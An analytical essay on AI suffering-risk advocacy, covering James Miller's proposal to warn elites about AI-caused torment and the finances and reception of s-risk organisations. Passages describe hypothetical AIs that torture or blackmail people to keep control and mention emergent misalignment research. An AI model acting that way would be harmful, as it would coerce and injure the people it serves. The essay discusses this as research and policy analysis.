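James Miller thinks warnings that AI could kill everyone have failed. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, have issued such warnings, yet the people in charge have not slowed down. Miller says these leaders are used to hearing similar things about nuclear war and climate change. Ordinary people may be afraid, but technology executives don't answer to voters, and AI develops too fast for elections to keep up. He therefore wants to influence a small elite. Its members are often asked for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe, and he would also ask for their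 "P(suffering)".

His central claim is that pain commands attention in a way death does not, since everyone is used to the idea of dying. Medieval nobles knew they would die and carried on as before, but fear of endless agony made them pay for cathedrals and monasteries and risk their lives on crusades. He adds that Dante's *Inferno* is still popular, and that Roko's basilisk became notorious despite its fringe premises. The basilisk is a thought experiment, first posted on LessWrong, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it.

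Miller also changes who suffers, defining suffering risks as futures in which large numbers of humans endure intense and lasting pain. He drops the cosmic scale and mostly drops digital minds, though a short later passage discusses simulated minds in agony, on the condition that they are conscious. Politicians can therefore accept his warning without believing that software can feel, and can imagine their own children among the victims. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did best, gives some support to the change. But most of the reasons for calling s-risks worse than extinction depend on the cosmic numbers he leaves out.

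He then explains why the threat of death might fail to deter powerful people in particular. For most of history, whoever could kill the most people had an advantage, so a technology that could destroy the world looks worth getting before a rival does. A machine that torments its makers offers no such advantage to whoever builds it first.

A second explanation concerns leaders who are old and selfish. They will die soon anyway, but fast progress in AI might let them live long enough to live forever. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Say that racing ahead gives such a leader a 20 per cent chance of a very long and happy life, worth 100 units, and otherwise AI kills everyone. Dying a few years early costs the leader almost nothing, so count it as zero. Now add a 1 per cent chance of very long torment, worth −10,000:

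Extinction only: 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 0 = +20

With torment: 0.20 × 100 + 0.79 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −80

The leader should race in the first case and hold back in the second. This is the cleverest part of the essay because it identifies someone whom a warning of extinction couldn't sway. But the result depends on the probability of torment. At Baumann's minimum of one in a thousand, the torment subtracts only 10 units, and the leader should still race. Miller thinks suffering on this scale is less likely than extinction, but he recommends talking about it because it might influence the elite more.

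### Rules, Cortés and blackmail

Miller argues that the threat of suffering would also lead to better rules. Countries already ban torture whatever its uses, and he wants a similar ban on AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering. Regulators could then judge systems by their behaviour instead of arguing about the chance of extinction. A system would fail if it made threats or manipulated people's emotions to keep control.

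This part of the proposal is attractive, and a regulator could look for threats more easily than for a tendency to end the world. Other parts are harder to carry out. Miller wants engineers to make systems physically unable to control people through pain or fear, but he doesn't explain how anyone would do that with a system that can talk.

Miller describes several ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI ordered to keep humans alive could do so and still make their lives unbearable. AIs might also compete for control of human workers while human labour was still valuable. Miller compares this to the position of Hernán Cortés, who was racing other Spaniards to conquer the Aztecs and, Miller says, used torture because it worked. On this account, once AIs no longer needed human labour, they would have no reason to torture people for it. An AI that didn't care about people could also blackmail one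 that did, so aligning only one AI might be worse than aligning none. Christiano had made a similar point in 2017 about civilisations that hate suffering.

Two of Miller's arguments are in tension. He thinks public discussion of s-risks helps a little with alignment, because language models learn from what people write and would absorb the message that cruelty is wrong. But he also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said that models tend to do better "if you threaten them", and warns that an AI might learn from its training data that threats are an effective way to control people. An essay explaining how an AI could use torture as leverage is also training data, so it might teach that lesson.

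Near the end, Miller addresses readers who believe in quantum immortality, the idea that in a branching universe a person's experience always continues in some branch where they survive. These readers can't count on extinction to end their experience and may expect to survive in a world where a hostile AI keeps them alive. He also tells them that fear of s-risks should not lead them to end their lives. The warning is right, but an appeal meant for politicians shouldn't need one. It is meant for the readers Geoffrey Miller had worried about, and it appears in a part of the essay that only a small group of enthusiasts could find persuasive.

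### Would politicians listen to talk of hell?

The post ended with −2 points and nine comments. LessWrong's voters don't seem to object to the subject itself, since a 2023 post about making AIs less spiteful got 118 points and Drescher's question about "AI hell" got 95. They may have disliked the argument, the style or the digressions. They also weren't the people James Miller wanted to frighten, so the score is weak evidence of whether the idea would work.

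The main critic in the comments didn't believe that the old warnings had failed because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" sounded too mild. The critic also thought that s-risks were even more speculative than extinction, and so harder to justify focusing on. Comparisons with hell, in the critic's view, would make matters worse, because people would dismiss the whole thing as religious thinking about the apocalypse presented in scientific language.

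Miller answered that the audience had to include the Trump administration, so a connection with religion might be an advantage. He also gave examples of how poorly the public had received warnings of extinction. Altman had told the US Senate that AI might kill everyone, and people thought he was talking about job losses. Students at Miller's college hated Musk but did not know that he had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the technology he was helping to build might annihilate everyone. Even AI's water use got more attention than these warnings.

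These examples don't fit his theory well. The students couldn't have dismissed the warning, because they had never heard it, and some of Altman's listeners had misunderstood him. If that is typical, giving the same warning more often and more clearly might be enough. Warnings about AI can find an audience. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that a film about superintelligence from 80,000 Hours had passed 10 million views, and one about a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler had passed 3 million. Miller's real complaint was that people in power hadn't changed course, and view counts don't show that they have. But there is no evidence yet that warnings about hell would do better.

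The critic pointed out that fear of extinction does seem to motivate people to act on climate change, as with the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. AI's water use had a different advantage, because it is happening now, anyone can measure it, and people were already worried about water shortages before AI. Miller thought this was reasonable, but replied that Republicans, whom he considered the priority, detested Extinction Rebellion.

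His reply about religious politicians is weaker than it looks. A crusader believed he would burn in hell because a Church he already trusted told him so, and the Church also told him how to avoid it. Miller has no such authority and cannot promise a senator personal salvation. One senator slowing down an AI company would only slightly lower the chance of a disaster that the senator may not live to see. This matters because psychologists have found that frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do. A devout politician who already fears hell may also not welcome an economist's warning about another one.

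Miller's position also has an awkward parallel in Banks's *Surface Detail*. He wants to prevent a hell, but he agrees with the defenders of the novel's virtual hells that fear is a useful way to influence behavior.

In 2025, Miller recommended using the resemblance between s-risks and religion as a selling point, whereas Daniel had carefully distinguished s-risks from Pascal's wager in 2017.

### Is it religion in scientific language?

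The accusation is older than Miller's post, and people usually make it about AI in general. One EA Forum post imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 20 years or in 200. He says that if people aren't ready, they will all die or, worse, there could be hell on Earth. If they prepare well, there will be heaven, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. The story clearly resembles talk about AI, though the writer did not mean to mock either group.

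The discussion under *The AI Messiah*, another EA Forum post, is about what follows if worries about AI belong in the same class as prophecies of the end of the world, which have a terrible track record. A commenter replied with the example of the Aztecs, whose prophets of doom might have been wrong every time until European invaders destroyed their civilisation. Many peoples have met invaders with much better technology and a fast-growing economy. If such cases outnumber failed religious prophecies, as they may, the record suggests that sudden catastrophes do sometimes happen.

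That is a fair answer for people who fear defeat or extinction, but a much weaker one for people who fear a hell. Conquest and the extinction of species have many precedents, while endless torment has been described only in religion and fiction. So the critic who thought that talk of hell would invite dismissal had a point, but it doesn't apply equally to all warnings about AI, because someone who talks about suffering at work or in war can at least refer to history.

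Scholars have had a related argument over whether transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, is religious. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* recounts that Robert Geraci considers it a religious movement because of its historical links with apocalyptic Christianity, while Bostrom rejects the label and points to the scientific and philosophical expertise of many transhumanists. Neither position settles whether a particular forecast is right, since a belief with religious origins can be true and experts can be wrong. But an appeal to the public depends on whether strangers keep listening, and its resemblance to religion may decide whether they do.

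Press criticism of the images of tortured copies is hard to find. Academic critics such as Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury have criticized the assumptions and biases of people who study existential risk, but simulated hells are at most a small part of what they object to. Perhaps the images don't bother outsiders much, or few outsiders have come across them. A more closely related complaint came from inside the forums, where a commenter was alarmed that longtermists kept weighing some horrifying scenario of low or unknown probability against certain and serious harm, and always gave the scenario more weight.

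### Less exotic victims

Some recent appeals focus on present suffering rather than a future hell. *We Must Remember That Our World Contains Hell*, a blog post introducing a worldview centred on extreme suffering, applies the word to the present, in which five million children under five die every year, about one every six seconds. Because these victims are real, readers can't object that they are speculative, though they may disagree about what to do.

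Leighton and Veldran (2026) wrote *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* in the language of a policy paper, for the policymakers and developers James Miller had also hoped to reach. They sort 21 kinds of suffering that AI might cause into human misuse, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. They are most interested in the last group. Even without a technical mistake, an AI that adopted humanity's present values might expand factory farming and make it permanent.

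Only two of the 21 entries explicitly mention suffering in AI systems or other digital minds. Most are about people and animals, and many, such as surveillance, addictive products and unemployment, have already begun. A minister could act on much of the list without taking a view on consciousness. But the list also includes problems far less severe than s-risks, such as unemployment, so a government could make progress on half the entries and do nothing about the worst ones. When Leighton and Veldran announced the paper on the EA Forum in July 2026, the post got 16 points.

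James Miller also tried a more sober approach in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which pairs each of thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with similar historical cases. He expected people to dismiss the worries as fearmongering if they had nothing to compare them with. LessWrong's podcast included the essay in a feed reserved for posts that editors have chosen or that have scored at least 125 points.

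## Whether support for s-risk work grew or shrank

Measured by money, staff and recruits, s-risk work grew a great deal from a tiny start, but its record since 2022 has been mixed. These measures are better evidence that people went on to support the cause than forum votes and view counts, which show how many people noticed an appeal and liked it.

### From volunteers to two million pounds a year

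FRI had no expenses in 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its spending over the next few years is harder to follow because it was a project of larger organisations. From 2018, EAF counted FRI's finances as part of its own core spending, so EAF's accounts don't give a separate figure for the year after Daniel's talk.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned to spend $994,000 in 2020 and employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff. That budget was 35 times what FRI spent in 2014, but some of the increase came from EAF shifting to s-risks from its earlier work on global health, farm animals and fundraising. EAF also still had a project that raised money from professional poker players.

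CLR's figures as an independent British charity come from the Charity Commission's register, and the staff numbers for all three periods from Open Charities, a website that republishes charity data:

| Period | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m | 15 |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m | 17 |

Income seems to fall throughout, but the register gives only the end date of the first period, which lasted almost 18 months according to the *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Income in that period averaged about £190,000 a month, compared with £254,000 a month in 2023. However, CLR's work only moved to the new charity around the end of 2021, so if most of the money was for 2022, income did fall in 2023.

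Staff costs are a better guide than total spending to how much work CLR was doing. The 2023 total includes £290,517 of depreciation, nearly half of it an extra write-down because CLR had decided to leave its office. Staff costs were £937,000 in 2023, compared with £882,000 for the longer first period.

The figures for 2024 are easier to compare. CLR's income fell by 24 per cent, while its spending rose by 17 per cent and it gained four employees. It had built up reserves of £2.7 million by the end of 2023, and reserves like these can let a charity grow for a year or two while its support shrinks.

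The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would have liked to grow faster. Its *CLR Budget 2024* included a full version costing $3.75 million and a middle version costing $2.86 million. CLR actually spent about $3 million.

The following year was difficult for the Center on Long-Term Risk, for reasons unrelated to its public image. Executive director Jesse Clifton stepped down in January, and one of the two people who took over left in August. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the departures forced it to cut back on building a community of people interested in s-risks. The center asked donors for $400,000 to hire three to five people in 2026 and keep a year's reserves.

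In its appeal to donors, *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) put its usual yearly budget at around $125,000, less than a twentieth of what CLR spent in 2024. CRS expected to need at least $200,000 the next year because it had grown. That amount would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

### A few large donors

These totals are a poor measure of how many people support the cause, because a few donors can change them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists 19 donations. Two anonymous donations, of $1,000,000 and €387,000, made up more than 90% of the money. The other 17 totaled a little over $100,000, and the smallest was £3.13.

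If the largest donor had given to something else that winter, the total would have dropped by about two-thirds, even if every reader of s-risk essays had become more supportive. One wealthy new supporter would have raised the total, even if other readers had lost interest. Neither change would be strong evidence of what the typical reader thought of tortured digital copies.

Institutional funders matter just as much. Open Philanthropy's million-dollar grant to EAF covered two years, so one year's share was about half of EAF's planned budget for 2020. CLR's later funders included Polaris Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that CLR had also advised on grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CLR $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. The people who decide on such grants usually know the field well and are unlikely to be swayed by a television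 episode.

CRS gets all its money from individuals, so its budget may be a better measure of support among ordinary donors. The budget has clearly been growing, but it started so small that one new donor could pay for an extra employee.

### Recruits

In 2019, EAF advised 13 people who were considering s-risk careers. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk had calls or meetings with more than 150 potential contributors. It thought perhaps five to ten of them could turn out to be really valuable, and described the growth of its community as "modest".

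CLR partly blamed this on its own caution in communicating about s-risks, which it said limited its options for outreach. Insiders had mostly worried about reputational damage from careless writing, but here they acknowledged a drawback of restraint. However, the caution covered much more than graphic scenes, and CLR was also short of staff. It didn't suggest that frightening stories would have brought in better recruits.

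CLR's introductory course, an online series of workshops, had 14 participants in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Its summer research fellowship took nine people in 2022, ten in 2023 and four in 2025. CLR received a record number of applications in 2025 but deliberately kept the group small so that each fellow would have a good mentor.

Some recruits also leave for neighbouring fields. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left CLR for OpenAI in early 2022, and former summer fellows have gone to AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. CLR presented the fellows' moves to donors as an achievement. A talk about s-risks could therefore count as a success if it led someone into AI safety, even if that person never appeared in the figures for s-risk work.

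### The rating from 80,000 Hours

The careers charity 80,000 Hours publishes a list of what it considers the world's most pressing problems, which its readers use to choose jobs. In 2022, according to the EA Forum, it called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning that they might rank among the top problems after closer study. Benjamin Hilton's 80,000 Hours profile *'S-risks'* (September 2022) said research on reducing them might be particularly important and estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked on them.

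Two years later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) reorganised the list, adding a category of "emerging challenges" for problems that could compete with the top ones but were still very uncertain. The examples were the moral status of digital minds, space governance and stable totalitarianism. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) then named s-risks as one of the charity's "emerging priorities", which it described as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. S-risks were still under that heading in the site's menu in November 2026.

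So the rating has hardly changed. "Potential highest priority" and "emerging priority" both mean that a problem might belong at the top, but that nobody has done enough work to be sure. 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety was in a similar position around 2014, and that its pioneers had an unusually large impact partly because they were the only ones working on it.

The charity moved factory farming up to its top group in 2024. One of its reasons was that people who doubt the future will be good on balance should care more about improving its quality or relieving present suffering. That reasoning would support work on s-risks too. But factory farming also had billions of visible victims and a developed field working to help them.

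80,000 Hours had tagged 11 items with "S-risks" by November 2026, compared with 18 for the moral status of digital minds and 29 for power-seeking AI. Three of the 11 were from 2026, more than from any earlier year. But nine of the 11 were podcast episodes with titles about other subjects, such as conscious machines, AI and democracy, and feeding people through a nuclear winter. Only the 2022 profile has s-risks in its title.

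### What effective altruists were asked

The EA Survey asks people in the movement how much priority different causes should get. About 1,850 people answered those questions in 2024. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report ratings for AI risks, biosecurity, animal welfare and several other causes, but not for s-risks. A respondent who cared most about s-risks might have given a high rating to AI risks or to "other x-risks", and the results wouldn't show why.

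The closest survey question was whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that 27 per cent of respondents agreed and 43 per cent disagreed in 2022. In 2024 the average answer was about a tenth of a point closer to agreement on a five-point scale. Many respondents chose "strongly disagree" and many others chose the neutral answer.

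This is only indirect evidence about s-risks, because the question doesn't mention suffering. A person could disagree because they think software can't feel, expect few digital minds to exist, or reject adding up value in this way. Someone could also agree and look forward to a universe full of happy programs.

The average changed by only a tenth of a point, which suggests that opinions about digital minds changed very little in two years that included the release of ChatGPT and the animated video. If vivid stories were winning over or putting off large numbers of effective altruists, one might expect a bigger change. A small group could still have changed its mind without moving the average much.

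### Papers by outsiders

A few academics outside FRI took up the subject soon after Daniel's talk and Sotala and Gloor's paper. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (*Futures*, 2018), Émile P. Torres argued that settling space could lead to constant and catastrophic wars. This challenged Bostrom's rule that humanity should above all maximise its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In *Risks of Space Colonization* (*Futures*, 2021), Marko Kovic considered similar dangers, including the spread of wild animals to other planets. Steven Umbrello and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner discussed s-risks from AI systems with bodies in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering* (2019).

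In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. If everyone obeyed the ban, it would prevent every s-risk that depends on sentient software, at least until it expired. It would also rule out the happy digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for.

These papers show that the idea had spread beyond the forums. But four examples from four years are too few to show whether academic interest was rising, and a paper that discusses s-risks doesn't necessarily support work on them. Measuring uptake would require counting citations year by year and reading enough of the citing papers to see what their authors thought.

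### Why the dates can't settle it

Daniel gave his talk in 2017, EAF wrote its guidelines in 2019, and Rational Animations released its video in May 2024. Comparing these dates with the figures might not reliably show whether the talk, guidelines or video had an effect.

The comparison can support opposite conclusions, and the evidence for both is weak. CLR's income fell by 24 per cent in the year of the video, which could mean that talk of fates worse than extinction put donors off. But the video came out in May, and donors may have settled some of that year's grants long before. Applications to CLR's fellowship reached a record the next year, which could mean that the video inspired people, though a commenter on Clifton's review of 2023 pointed out that applications were already surprisingly strong that year, before the video came out.

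It is hard to tell how many applications a video brought in. Suppose a fellowship gets 100 applications in the year before a video and 150 in the year after, while applications to similar AI safety programmes that no video promoted grow by 40 per cent. The fellowship would then have expected 140 applications even without the video. The video might account for the other ten, but so might a better website or a later deadline.

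The guidelines are a slightly better case because EAF itself linked them to Open Philanthropy's grant. But the link concerned pessimism and cooperation in general, not simulated hells.

CLR and CRS could easily run a better test by asking every applicant and donor what first interested them in s-risks and what nearly put them off. A few hundred answers would be more informative than the dates, even though people's memories of such things are unreliable and the survey would miss those who were put off for good.

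### The collapse of FTX

The sharpest change in CLR's finances came at the end of 2022, when it cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent and its staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the remaining money would last six months. CLR attributed the shortfall to "recent events".

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on the long-term future. The fund's team resigned the same day and said it probably could not honour its promises to grantees, according to a Reuters story carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). CLR probably had these events in mind, though its appeal does not name them. The collapse would have affected even groups with no FTX grant, because many organisations were suddenly asking the remaining donors for help.

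FTX's collapse explains the timing of the cut much better than s-risk imagery does, since nothing notable happened to the imagery that month. The damage to CLR's finances was short-lived. CLR raised roughly $1.5 million in its appeal, twice its minimum goal, and its 2023 income exceeded its spending by about £1 million.

### Unpopular values and low probabilities

Most people don't share the moral views that make s-risks a priority. Even among effective altruists in 2022, only 46 per cent agreed that effects on the very distant future matter most when deciding how to do good, while 37 per cent disagreed. Agreement was slightly lower in 2024. Fewer still also hold a suffering-focused ethics, although people can support s-risk work without it.

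This could help explain why the field is small, but it stays roughly constant, so it can't explain why CLR's income fell in one year and rose in another.

The gap between the two organisations might be just as wide if their values were equally popular. CLR dates back to 2013 and took over much of what EAF had built, including its links with large funders, while CRS started in 2020 without those links. Values may still play a part, since CRS openly promotes suffering-focused ethics and CLR mostly studies conflict between AI systems.

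Doubts about probability are another steady influence on support. In 2022, 66 per cent of respondents were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, and 19 per cent were not, so these doubts can't be a simple dislike of low probabilities. But only 37 per cent endorsed being roughly neutral about risk even if it made them more likely to achieve nothing, and 41 per cent rejected it.

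A person can consistently hold both attitudes. They might back a project with a one per cent chance of preventing a disaster they consider likely, but refuse one with the same chance of preventing a disaster they consider a one-in-a-thousand possibility. The second project has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. The survey didn't measure how likely people thought an s-risk was, so it can't show how many would reason this way.

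### The growth of AI safety

In August 2022, Hilton estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about 300 people were working on the problem, at least six times the estimate for s-risks a month later. AI safety has grown quickly since then. Effective altruists have rated AI risks higher in successive surveys, and by 2024 about 70 per cent considered them a top or near-top priority.

This growth draws away s-risk researchers who could have stayed and offers donors worried about AI many other places to give, but it also makes people more willing to listen. In 2024, respondents who thought digital minds would hold most of the future's value tended to rate AI risks more highly, so the two concerns often go together.

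It also makes CLR's budget harder to interpret. In its 2022 appeal, CLR gave donors four reasons to contribute: reducing s-risks, helping AI systems cooperate, understanding how agents might coordinate without contact, and doing general research on the long-term future. A donor who wasn't worried about s-risks could have given for any of the last three. CLR's income may rise because more people care about AI, with s-risk work benefiting by association.

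Some advocates see this overlap as an advantage. Magnus Vinding, who co-founded CRS, has argued for judging policies by proxies for future suffering, such as how much power cruel people have, because particular disasters are so hard to predict. Many of these proxies matter to people who have never heard of s-risks, since nearly everyone would like fewer sadists in government and fewer wars between powerful AI systems. An advocate who starts from those goals doesn't need to persuade listeners that software can suffer.

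The drawback is the same as with Leighton and Veldran's list: a government could adopt many of these policies and still ignore suffering subroutines.

CRS hasn't settled on a single approach. For 2026 it planned a second introductory fellowship, in-person meetings, and Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, whose title emphasises the motive rather than the disaster. It also wanted to experiment with video, which could bring back the vivid scenes that researchers had largely dropped, depending on who writes the scripts.

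### A comparison with AI welfare

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would owe them if they can. They share the most controversial assumption of most s-risk scenarios, that software might feel, but usually discuss it without astronomical numbers of victims or scenes of torture. If their work has attracted more support than s-risk work, those images might be part of the reason.

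Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its own models in April 2025. That August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, much as rime had wanted in 2023. The company presented this as a precaution with little downside, given its uncertainty about whether the models matter morally. No AI company has an equivalent programme with s-risks in its name.

Other comparisons show a smaller difference. 80,000 Hours puts digital minds and s-risks in the same category. In 2024 it estimated that only dozens of people worked full time on understanding the moral status of digital minds, with a few small sources of funding. The s-risk field was about that size in 2022. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million, nearly ten times what CLR wanted that year, and listed digital rights among the areas Forethought hoped to investigate. But Forethought studies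 the whole transition to superintelligent AI and also wanted the money for work on space governance and preventing coups, so the $3.9 million can't be counted as support for AI welfare.

The two subjects differ in more than their imagery. AI welfare concerns products that companies already sell, and a company can act on it this year by changing how a chatbot behaves. Engineers have no similar fix for a war between future superintelligences. Fear appeals tend to work better when people can take the recommended action, so AI welfare might have done better even if its advocates had constantly talked about hell. The fields also overlap somewhat, since 80,000 Hours filed interviews with two philosophers of digital minds, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, under s-risks too.

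CLR's own research is a closer comparison, because the organisation and its aims stay the same. In 2022 it published a series of posts on the Alignment Forum about when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems. It reported that the series "didn't get much engagement". In 2025 it worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave maliciously in many others. CLR cares about this because a malicious AI seems especially likely to cause suffering on purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and others followed up on the research.

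Both pieces of work were technical, and neither used a simulated hell to make its case. The first was neglected anyway. The later research included something that other laboratories could test on their own models, and it appeared when far more people were working on AI safety.
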